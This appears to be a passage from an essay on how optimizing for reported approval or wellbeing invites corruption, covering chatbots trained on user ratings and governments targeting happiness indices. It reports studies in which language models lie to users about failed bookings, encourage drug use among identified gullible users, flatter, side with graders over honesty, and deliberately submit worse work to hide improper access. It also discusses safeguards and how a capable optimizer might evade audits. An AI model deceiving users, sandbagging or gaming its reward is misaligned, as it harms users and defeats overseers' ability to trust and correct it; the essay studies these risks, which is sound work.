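In training, "cheaper" means easier to reinforce. Training strengthens behaviours that the model already shows occasionally and that earn high scores. A warmer tone is easy to reinforce because some responses are warmer than others from the start and users react at once. Advice that leaves someone better off in a year is hard to reinforce because users rate it long before they benefit.

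### Simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which language models, rather than real people, played the users and rated the answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. After each round, they trained it towards the best-rated responses and away from the worst-rated ones.

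In one setting, a user asks for a flight and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, so it learned to do that. The chatbot behaved well in both settings at the start, but changed within a few rounds.

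Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Most users were independent-minded and rated sensible advice highly, while a few were gullible and rated encouragement highly. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

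Suppose 98 users out of 100 approve of sensible advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice earns 98 thumbs-ups, while one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of earns 100, so training favours the second. The harm is also easy to miss, because someone who read 20 of the second chatbot's conversations at random would have a 67% chance of seeing only sensible advice.

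Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the behaviour too. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes one harmful behaviour replaced another. In the booking task, lying about the flight had been the easiest way to avoid a bad rating. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

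When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the finding means that a stated concern for wellbeing is poor evidence of good advice.

The researchers invented the gullible users, so the result applies to real chatbots only if some real people reward harmful answers, though not many need to.

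### Hearts and flattery in real products

To test training on approval with real users, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training put on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
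|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages that contain "bye" are twice as likely as others to get one. The version of the model with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye again and again to a user who was typing gibberish. Another response, to a greeting, was that it had been nice chatting. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

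But the farewells explain little of the gain. If a message with "bye" gets a heart 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, two extra farewells per hundred messages add about 2 hearts per 100,000 messages, out of a total gain of 28. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

A user who gives a heart to a cheerful answer they like is reporting honestly, so this isn't corruption in the way that forging a record is. Yet training on hearts seems to have made the assistant more likeable but less useful. The versions trained this way asked about half as many follow-up questions, and their helpfulness scores fell, though those scores are also estimates, made by a model trained on expert judgements.

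The training ran on 256 specialised processors for one or two days. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, it would cost between $18,000 and $37,000 to make a change that could reach every user at once.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because several changes came at once, the episode is weaker evidence about training on ratings than Meta's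 controlled test.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment. A company that never trains on ratings can still optimize for them by releasing whichever version people rate best.

### Why people reward flattery

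Flattery is common well beyond that one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

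Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got affirmation were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

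The "dependence" in the title means only this stated intention to return, since the experiments didn't track whether anyone did. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so disapproval may account for part of the difference. The experiments didn't include training a model on the participants' ratings, but they do show which answers that training would have rewarded.

The other person in the quarrel, who might have received an apology, never rates the chatbot. A national wellbeing survey could include that person, so in this respect a population score is a better target than a thumbs-up.

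Ratings from actual use fit the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, or make value judgements and personal decisions on the user's behalf. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than the baseline.

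Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may want to defer to a chatbot, in which case a high rating isn't a mistake. But some users who sent personal messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, feeling that the words weren't their own. A rating given at the end of a conversation can't reflect regret that comes afterwards.

### When the customer finds out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the rating comes after the regret. They start from the idea that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. If U is the benefit that the customer eventually gets, then:

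immediate rating ≈ E[U | what the customer believes]

hindsight rating ≈ E[U | how the purchase turned out]

Here E means the expected value. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing what the customer believes, even if U stays the same or falls. It can raise the hindsight rating that way only if the customer still holds the false belief after seeing the outcome.

In the main experiment, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three options, but the customer has to ask for them. Buying nothing gives a U of 0, and buying something without the feature gives −1. For a suitable purchase, U is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one gives 1.

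The researchers trained small Llama models on ratings from a larger model that played the customer. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while U fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, the larger model simulated the outcome before rating the advice. Both satisfaction and U rose, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions was suitable.

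Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 real people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, U (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Yet before they learned the outcome, they rated it about as highly as the others rated the honest one. With about 100 people per chatbot, the 0.05 gap in ratings could easily be chance. Training on these immediate ratings would have done almost nothing to favor honesty.

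Hindsight works well here because anyone can check a television's resolution. But someone who took advice about a marriage may never learn how the alternative would have gone, so they could hold a false belief about it for years.

### Aiming at the grader

A model could produce all of these results without representing ratings. Meta's chatbot could have said "bye" more often because training had strengthened that habit. The theoretical argument about tampering, by contrast, concerns agents that work out where their reward comes from and pursue it. Critics doubted that training produces such agents.

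Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, an automated program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.

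Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In an early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied.

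This is good evidence against the view that training only produces habits. But the models had no safety training, and the grader was a program, so the study doesn't show how they would treat a person's approval. A model that acts on its beliefs about a grader might also act on its beliefs about a wellbeing survey if the survey determined its reward, but that is an inference.

Altering the reward itself is rarer. Williams and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues that tested whether models could progress from flattery to tampering with their reward. The researchers had to design the sequence of training tasks carefully, and even then tampering was very rare. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect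 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model hid its access to the answers but didn't change anyone's rating.

Pleasing users, deceiving them and altering records therefore have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Behaviour | Simulations and experiments | Products in use |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing users at some cost to usefulness or judgement | Shown by Williams and colleagues with simulated users | Shown in Meta's controlled test, and probably in OpenAI's withdrawn update |
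| Deceiving users to get a better rating | Shown by Williams and colleagues, and by Liang and colleagues with real shoppers as well | Not clearly shown, though flattery can leave users with false beliefs |
| Altering ratings or the reward | Very rare, in training designed to test for it | Not shown for user ratings |

The order probably reflects access as much as difficulty. A chatbot can flatter or lie in its ordinary replies, but it usually can't reach the database that stores the thumbs-ups. The lack of cases in the last row is therefore weak evidence about an AI system whose job includes managing survey data.

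### Does the advice improve people's lives?

A chatbot's advice might make people's lives better even if it also flatters them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI advice with the most popular replies on Reddit and ranked the AI advice higher overall. But they judged the advice itself, so their ranking doesn't show whether following it helped anyone.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. More than 60% said they had done so even when the stakes were high.

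The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and wellbeing into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had talked about their problems scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and wellbeing in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level. Since everybody talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how either conversation compares with none. It also tested a single conversation with a 2024 model, and a newer model might do better over several months.

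Still, the chatbot in this trial easily influenced what people did, and its advice brought them no measurable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. That fits the argument that corrupting wellbeing reports is easier than improving lives, but the trial didn't test whether a chatbot could persuade people to give higher answers on a survey, which is different from persuading them to go for a run. People also have some resistance to persuasion. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they seldom took an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

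### A mode for wellbeing

Luettgau and colleagues used the questionnaires to evaluate a chatbot, not to train it. No published study seems to describe a language model trained on people's answers to a wellbeing questionnaire, so for AI the first premise of the argument is still mostly a proposal.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the most direct version of that proposal in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode optimized for long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. Users could ask the chatbot to do a task, think with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. Users who had agreed to follow-up questions would answer them days or weeks later. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, and then to train it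 once researchers had validated them. For larger studies, they suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

This would remove the reward for a pleasant answer that leaves someone worse off a month later. But in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, advice on personal problems produced no lasting gain over a chat about hobbies. Replications of the mood experiments suggest that cheering people up before they answer raises their reported life satisfaction by a tenth or two of a point. A chatbot whose reward depended on the questionnaire might therefore earn more by reminding users every day how far they had come than by giving good advice, and the reminders would take almost no resources.

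A follow-up at an unpredictable time would make this harder for a human flatterer, who can't be there every day, but not for a chatbot that people use daily. If the chatbot could also see who had agreed to the follow-up, it could encourage only those people. If unhappy users stopped using the mode and ignored the questionnaire, the average would rise without anyone feeling better.

Anderson and colleagues propose training on separate targets for truthfulness, support and users' control over their own decisions instead of a single wellbeing score. They also want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They discuss the objection that long-term follow-up is too noisy and intrusive. They accept that follow-up is difficult, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny.

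The noise is a serious practical problem because a company would need about 6,300 respondents per version to detect a difference of 0.1 points in life satisfaction, the same number as the survey office in the earlier example. It would also have to wait weeks for their answers, whereas a thumbs-up arrives in seconds.

The paper therefore suggests three kinds of training signal. The first takes the fewest resources and scores each response for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second takes more and uses a model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by what users later report, such as how much regret they feel.

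A chatbot could satisfy the cheapest signal by adding a stock sentence about the other person's feelings to every answer, much as Meta's chatbot added "bye". The predictive model has a similar weakness, because Meta's chatbot also learned to exploit a model's predictions. Later regret is harder to fake, although a chatbot might still persuade someone that a bad decision was good. A company that wants to spend as little as possible on a wellbeing mode would start with the cheapest signal, which is probably also the easiest to game.

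## What would make corrupting the report the dearer route?

A company or ministry that wants honest answers can spend money to make them harder to corrupt. In the cost model, corruption is the better option for the optimizer when F + pD is lower than the cost of the real gain, where F is the cost of getting access, p is the chance of detection, and D is the penalty. Most safeguards raise F or p. Some force the optimizer to reach more people. A few change what earns the reward, so that corruption earns nothing even when F + pD is low.

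### Taking the survey away from the people it judges

An independent statistical office makes wellbeing reports harder to corrupt. If the office writes the questionnaire, draws the sample and keeps the data, a minister who wants to change scores of 5 to 8 has to bribe or bully a statistician, who may refuse or tell a newspaper.

Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, doubts that a statistical office can stay independent. He compares statistical offices with central banks, few of which he considers independent in practice, and thinks nobody can "completely isolate a public institution from the political power play". Academics might notice manipulation, but they depend on the government for research money and advisory posts, so they may keep quiet. This is plausible, but an office can be useful without being perfectly independent, because a minister who has to pressure several reluctant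 officials runs a bigger risk than one who can change the figures himself.

Having an independent body run the survey does little to protect the respondents, though. In Jiangsu, the provincial government ran the survey, and the local officials it was judging coached the villagers instead.

Frey would rather have trade unions, environmental groups and others publish competing happiness indices, with each group having to defend its choices. These groups have interests too, and a union might welcome a low score under a hostile government. But if two bodies put the same question to separate random samples, anyone can compare the results. With 5,000 respondents each and a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone will rarely put the two averages more than 0.08 points apart. If an office inflated its index by 0.05 points a year, there would be no suspicious jump, but after three years the index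 would be 0.15 points above its rival. The two surveys have to use the same wording and the same kind of interview, or a difference in method could look like fraud.

### Keeping the sample secret

An optimizer that doesn't know who is in the sample has to reach everybody. In the city of a million adults with 1,000 respondents, paying people £1,000 each to lie would cost £1 million if the optimizer knew who the respondents were and £1 billion if it didn't.

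Secrecy helps much less against methods that cost little per person. Sending every adult a 50p leaflet costs £500,000, while actually raising wellbeing by one point across the whole city costs £6 billion.

The prize in Shiqiao avoided the problem even for bribes, because it was only for people who got the call. Secret ballots partly solve this in elections, because vote buyers have less reason to pay a voter who can't prove how she voted. A survey that let people answer alone on a screen, and left them no copy, would make bribes less reliable in the same way. It wouldn't change the answers of people who had come to believe the leaflet.

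### Random halves and call records

Randomizing the order of the questions raises p. The office gives half the respondents one order and half another, then publishes both averages. A ministry that slipped in a flattering question would create a visible gap between the two averages, much as Gallup's political questions did.

Benjamin and colleagues list this among the safeguards psychologists recommend, along with repeating the question and using several questions instead of one. They also describe disagreement about how much is left to fix. One psychologist they cite considers the effects of irrelevant cues "generally minimal, if not nil", while Deaton thinks question order can make the ladder unusable for tracking a nation over time.

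With 2,500 people in each half, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least 0.16 points. An optimizer could combine several smaller effects, each of which would probably go undetected. It could also put the same flattering sentence in the introduction to both versions, and comparing the versions would not reveal it.

Call records offer a similar check on who answers surveys. Benjamin and colleagues describe an American study by Heffetz and Rabin that sorted respondents by how many phone calls it took to reach them. Men and women who were easiest to reach were about equally happy, but among people who were harder to reach, men were happier than women, and the gap grew with the number of calls. An office that gave up early would have missed a group of unhappy, probably busy women. Survey organizations already collect these records but seldom share them. Publishing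 them would cost almost nothing and would reveal when an office had started making fewer attempts to reach people, but it wouldn't show how happy the people who never respond are.

### Rating a grey circle

Calibration questions deal with differences in how people turn a feeling into a number. Two people's answers are comparable only if each point represents the same amount of feeling for both, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains.

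To find out how people use rating scales, Benjamin and colleagues ask everyone to rate the same things, such as how dark a circle is from 0 to 100. Suppose most people rate three circles 30, 50 and 70, and one woman rates them 40, 60 and 80. Her numbers seem to be 10 too high, so the researchers would correct her 75 for life satisfaction to 65. People can also spread their ratings further apart than others do, and the researchers found that a straight-line formula describes most of these differences well.

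Such questions could detect some of the rescaling that makes trends hard to interpret. They could also reveal general pressure to give high numbers, if people under that pressure rated the circles higher too. But a villager who has learned to say 95 when asked about happiness has no reason to rate the circles differently. In their data, about two thirds of the differences in how people use scales showed up on unrelated questions, which leaves about a third that the circle questions can't correct.

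Vignettes are a more direct test of whether people have changed how they use the scale. The interviewer describes a person's life and asks the respondent to rate it. If a year of broadcasts has led the neighbour from the earlier example to rate the same description of a hard life 6 instead of 4, her use of the scale has probably changed. The method assumes that everyone pictures the same life from the description, and that people rate strangers by the standard they use for themselves. Researchers who tested these assumptions for wellbeing have mostly rejected them.

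The corrections can also be large enough to reverse a ranking. In Gallup's worldwide data, women usually rate their lives higher than men do, but they also rate the people in vignettes higher. After a correction for this, women's scores were lower than men's. The choice of vignettes therefore helps determine the result, which gives an optimizer a new target.

### Checking answers against exits

Adding half a point to every record doesn't change the correlations with income and health, but it also doesn't change how many people quit their jobs, so comparing the reports with quit rates would be a better check.

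Kaiser and Oswald tested whether a single satisfaction score predicts exits better than a set of facts about income, family, education and work. The exits were changing jobs, moving, separating or going into hospital the following year, in Britain, Germany and Australia. The score did better in nine of twelve comparisons. Some margins were tiny (it explained 15.4% of the variation in German separations, against 15.1% for the set of facts), but it is impressive that one made-up number did so well. The link between satisfaction and exits remained when they compared each person's answers across years.

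An auditor could use this link to test the *level* of the scores. The British job figures given earlier imply that each extra point on the seven-point scale lowers the chance of quitting by about 3.75 percentage points. If someone inflated every score by half a point, the quit rate forecast from those scores would be about 1.9 percentage points too low, which is about three times the random error in a sample of 3,000 workers.

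The check is slower and rougher than it looks. The auditor has to wait for people to quit, and fewer people quit in a recession because there are fewer jobs to go to. That could hide the inflated scores completely. Kaiser and Oswald studied satisfaction with parts of life, so the auditor's survey would need those questions too, and they don't know whether the pattern holds in poorer countries. An optimizer that knew about the test could also make divorce harder or tie workers to their employers. Fewer people would then leave, and the inflated scores would look accurate.

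The check also fails to detect persuasion. If the broadcasts have made a woman sincerely content with a bad job, she will probably stay in it. Her behaviour confirms that she meant her answer, but the job is as bad as before.

### Ten indicators in one booklet

Frey and Gallus want governments to use many indicators, including national income, unemployment and inflation. They argue that politicians find it hard to distort them all, and that observers can detect distortions more easily when they have more figures to compare.

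Using several indicators makes corruption riskier when each one must be corrupted separately. If each act carries a 20% chance of exposure, someone who corrupts one indicator escapes 80% of the time, and someone who corrupts ten escapes about 11% of the time. But if all ten come from the same interviews, one act can corrupt them all, and the chance of escape stays at 80%. Coaching villagers on all sixteen questions in the Jiangsu booklet took hardly more effort than coaching them on one. So a second indicator helps most when it comes from different people and a different institution, as hospital admissions or tax records would.

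Frey also argues that national income is harder to falsify because much of it comes from market transactions. Few people will buy things they don't want just to mislead a statistician. (Officials can still falsify the totals, as he acknowledges.)

Indicators often disagree even when no one has tampered with them, which gives a corrupt official an excuse. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which women described themselves as less cheerful, more depressed and lonelier than men, but also as happier and more satisfied with their lives. If reported satisfaction and antidepressant prescriptions both rose, someone might have tampered with the survey, or more people might be getting treatment.

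A long list also gives a government more indicators to choose from. If ten unrelated indicators are all flat, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant rise by luck, and a minister can publicize that one. The list and the formula that combines it therefore have to stay fixed. If the reward depends on the lowest of the ten, the optimizer has to raise them all, whereas with an average it can push up whichever is easiest to corrupt and ignore the rest.

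### Rewards that ignore a forged file

None of these measures changes the optimizer's objective, which is a higher index. For AI systems, some researchers try to change the reward so that tampering doesn't raise it. This goes further than subtracting a penalty, which works only when somebody notices the tampering.

One of the two designs Everitt and colleagues discuss against input tampering is a *history-based* reward, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not just on its latest observation. In the diamond game, the agent would earn reward only if it took one step up, pushed the diamond to the right and then stopped. An agent that collected fake diamonds instead would earn nothing, however many diamonds its camera detected.

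They prove that such a reward exists whenever a fixed plan reliably does the task, but they point out that designers who already had the plan could simply program it. No one has a plan for raising a country's life satisfaction by a point, so a practical reward would have to cover many ways of succeeding. For example, the agent might be rewarded for a higher index only if its log showed no edits to the data and no contact with respondents. The agent would then have a reason to find a form of corruption that the designers hadn't listed, such as a broadcast campaign that could pass as public information.

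A *belief-based* reward follows Hibbard's suggestion and depends on what the agent believes about the world. If the agent edits the file to raise the index from 6.5 to 7.5, it knows what it did and still believes that people's average satisfaction is 6.5, so its reward doesn't change.

This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent might store 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1), then store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) after an update to its model. A reward function that wasn't adjusted for the change would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that cares how its future self will act may also resist such updates, though Everitt and colleagues describe a version that has no reason to.

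The agent also has to be able to observe, at least sometimes, how the task is going. In the diamond game, it can clear its lens and look at the real diamonds. A wellbeing survey never gives it such a clear view. An agent that learns by predicting answers needs beliefs about what people will *say*, and may never form separate beliefs about how they are. If it coached everyone to answer 8, it could believe that the average was 8. Belief-based rewards therefore protect well against forged records, but much less well against coached respondents.

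### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated world, *REALab*, to test whether agents tamper with their reward. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Moving one block falsifies the reward until the next update, like changing a single year's survey answers. Moving the other falsifies every later reward too, like adding a biased rule for cleaning the data.

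In decoupled approval, a training method developed by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, the agent takes one action and asks its supervisor for feedback on another, which it picks independently. Training then makes the action it asked about more or less likely, depending on the feedback.

Suppose an agent can fund clinics, which the supervisor rates 6, or edit the file, which the supervisor rates 1. While the file is corrupt, every rating the agent receives is 12 points too high. If the agent edits the file half the time, the average ratings are:

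| Training | Rating for funding clinics | Rating for editing the file |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: the agent gets a rating for what it did | 6 | 13 |
| Decoupled: it gets a rating for an independently chosen action | 12 | 7 |
| Decoupled, but tampering inflates only ratings for editing | 6 | 7 |

In ordinary training, editing gets all the false points. With decoupled approval, both actions get them equally, so clinics keep their true lead of 5. The main assumption, shown in the last row, is that tampering doesn't depend on the question. The method would fail if an agent persuaded its supervisor that editing files was a good idea.

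The supervisor also has to judge an action before anyone knows its outcome. This is easy when the action is forging a file, but people are poor at predicting what will satisfy them, so a supervisor might approve policies that sound kind but do little. Decoupled approval largely replaces the survey with one person's forecast, so errors in that forecast become the new problem.

### Waiting before asking

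Delaying ratings until the outcome is known makes corruption harder, because a false impression has to last until the person gives the rating. In the shopping experiment, training on hindsight ratings removed most of the reward for misleading customers.

Suppose people see through half of the remaining false impressions each month, while real gains halve every year. After three months, about 13% of the false gain is left and 84% of the real one, so measuring then strongly favours honest work. If measurement waits three years, the false gain has gone, but only 13% of the real gain remains, so the agent gets little reward for anything it does. For benefits that fade, the best delay is long enough to expose deception but short enough that people haven't yet mostly adapted.

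The figures are invented, and some false impressions last for life. Waiting also does nothing to discourage forgery.

### No target at all

Some economists would remove the reward for high reported wellbeing instead of trying to protect it from manipulation. In *Happiness and public policy*, Stutzer (2019) rejects the idea that governments should maximize any measure of wellbeing, partly because officials would have an incentive to manipulate the measure and citizens would have an incentive to misreport. He adds that people care about how decisions are made as well as their results, and he calls the benefit they get from the process *procedural utility*. A government that raised satisfaction by decree might lose some of it by leaving people out of the decision.

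He thinks wellbeing research should help people diagnose problems and compare institutions. Researchers might find, for example, that long unemployment hurts people far more than the lost wages explain. Parties could then propose different remedies and voters could choose between them, and nobody's budget would depend on next year's average wellbeing score. Frey and Gallus agree that citizens will benefit from happiness research only if parties compete. In *The use of happiness research for public policy* (2011), Frey and Stutzer criticize the usual approach for imagining a "benevolent dictator" who pursues people's happiness for them.

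Stutzer wrote in a journal issue devoted to this dispute. According to Akerlof, Oliver and Sunstein's *Editorial introduction* (2020), the issue opens with "a call for action" by the economists Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard, followed by increasingly critical replies. One reply, *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), objects that their programme is centralized and leaves policy to experts, and argues for a science of wellbeing in which the public takes part.

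Defenders of wellbeing policy can reply that governments also manipulate other statistics, such as inflation, and that the usual remedy is an independent office rather than ignoring the statistic. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the risk of manipulation is enough reason to reject wellbeing policy. But the comparison with inflation is weaker for self-reports, because no outside record can show that a 7 out of 10 is false. Frey also expects more manipulation of a happiness index than of other statistics if a government declares the index the single goal of policy.

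Giving up the target could also waste a great deal of money if the government then never ranks its options by their effect on wellbeing, because the cost of a WELLBY varies so widely. But it can rank them without rewarding anyone for the national score. Researchers can run trials, measure the gains, and publish the costs, while the ministry's budget depends on something other than the score. The people running a trial may still want it to succeed, so some incentive to corrupt the report remains, but an outsider can repeat the trial.

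The equivalent for an AI company is to use wellbeing surveys to evaluate a chatbot and not to train it.

### Against an abler optimizer

Safeguards would have to raise the cost of corruption a great deal before it exceeded the cost of improving lives. In the earlier example, a half-point rise for 50 million adults cost £150 billion to achieve honestly and about £1 billion to fake, including the expected penalty. Suppose five independent offices each run a survey, and the optimizer must corrupt all five, at £20 million each and with a 20% chance of exposure each time. The chance of getting caught rises to 67% and the expected cost to about £3.5 billion, which is still less than a fortieth of the cost of the honest route.

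Using five surveys does help when the target is small. At £6,000 per WELLBY, it raises the gain above which corruption is cheaper from about 0.003 points to about 0.012. A government that asks for a gain of 0.01 points can therefore make improving lives the cheaper option, as long as the optimizer can't lower the cost of corruption.

A more capable optimizer can probably get around safeguards meant to make corrupting the report harder than improving lives. Keeping the survey sample secret does little to stop a system that talks to most of the population every day, since influencing everyone takes it little more effort than influencing the sample. Randomizing the order of questions and having more offices collect the reports also help less if the system can break into all the offices' computers in the same way. Checking reports against behaviour may work for longer, because faking the results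 means changing what thousands of people do, but persuading people to sincerely believe their lives are better changes their behaviour too.

Everitt and colleagues say their design principles should work however capable the agent becomes, because an agent that gains nothing from tampering has no reason to use its abilities for it. This is an advantage over locks and audits, but it depends on the principles' assumptions being true. For wellbeing, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the agent's observations reveal how people's lives are going. Refusing to set a target also works at any level of ability, as long as nobody reintroduces the target by choosing the system with the highest scores.

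To check for persuasion, an auditor could tell a random half of the respondents what has influenced them, an experiment that Sumner's account of wellbeing suggests. But the auditor would need to know what the optimizer had done, and a capable optimizer would have a strong incentive to hide it.
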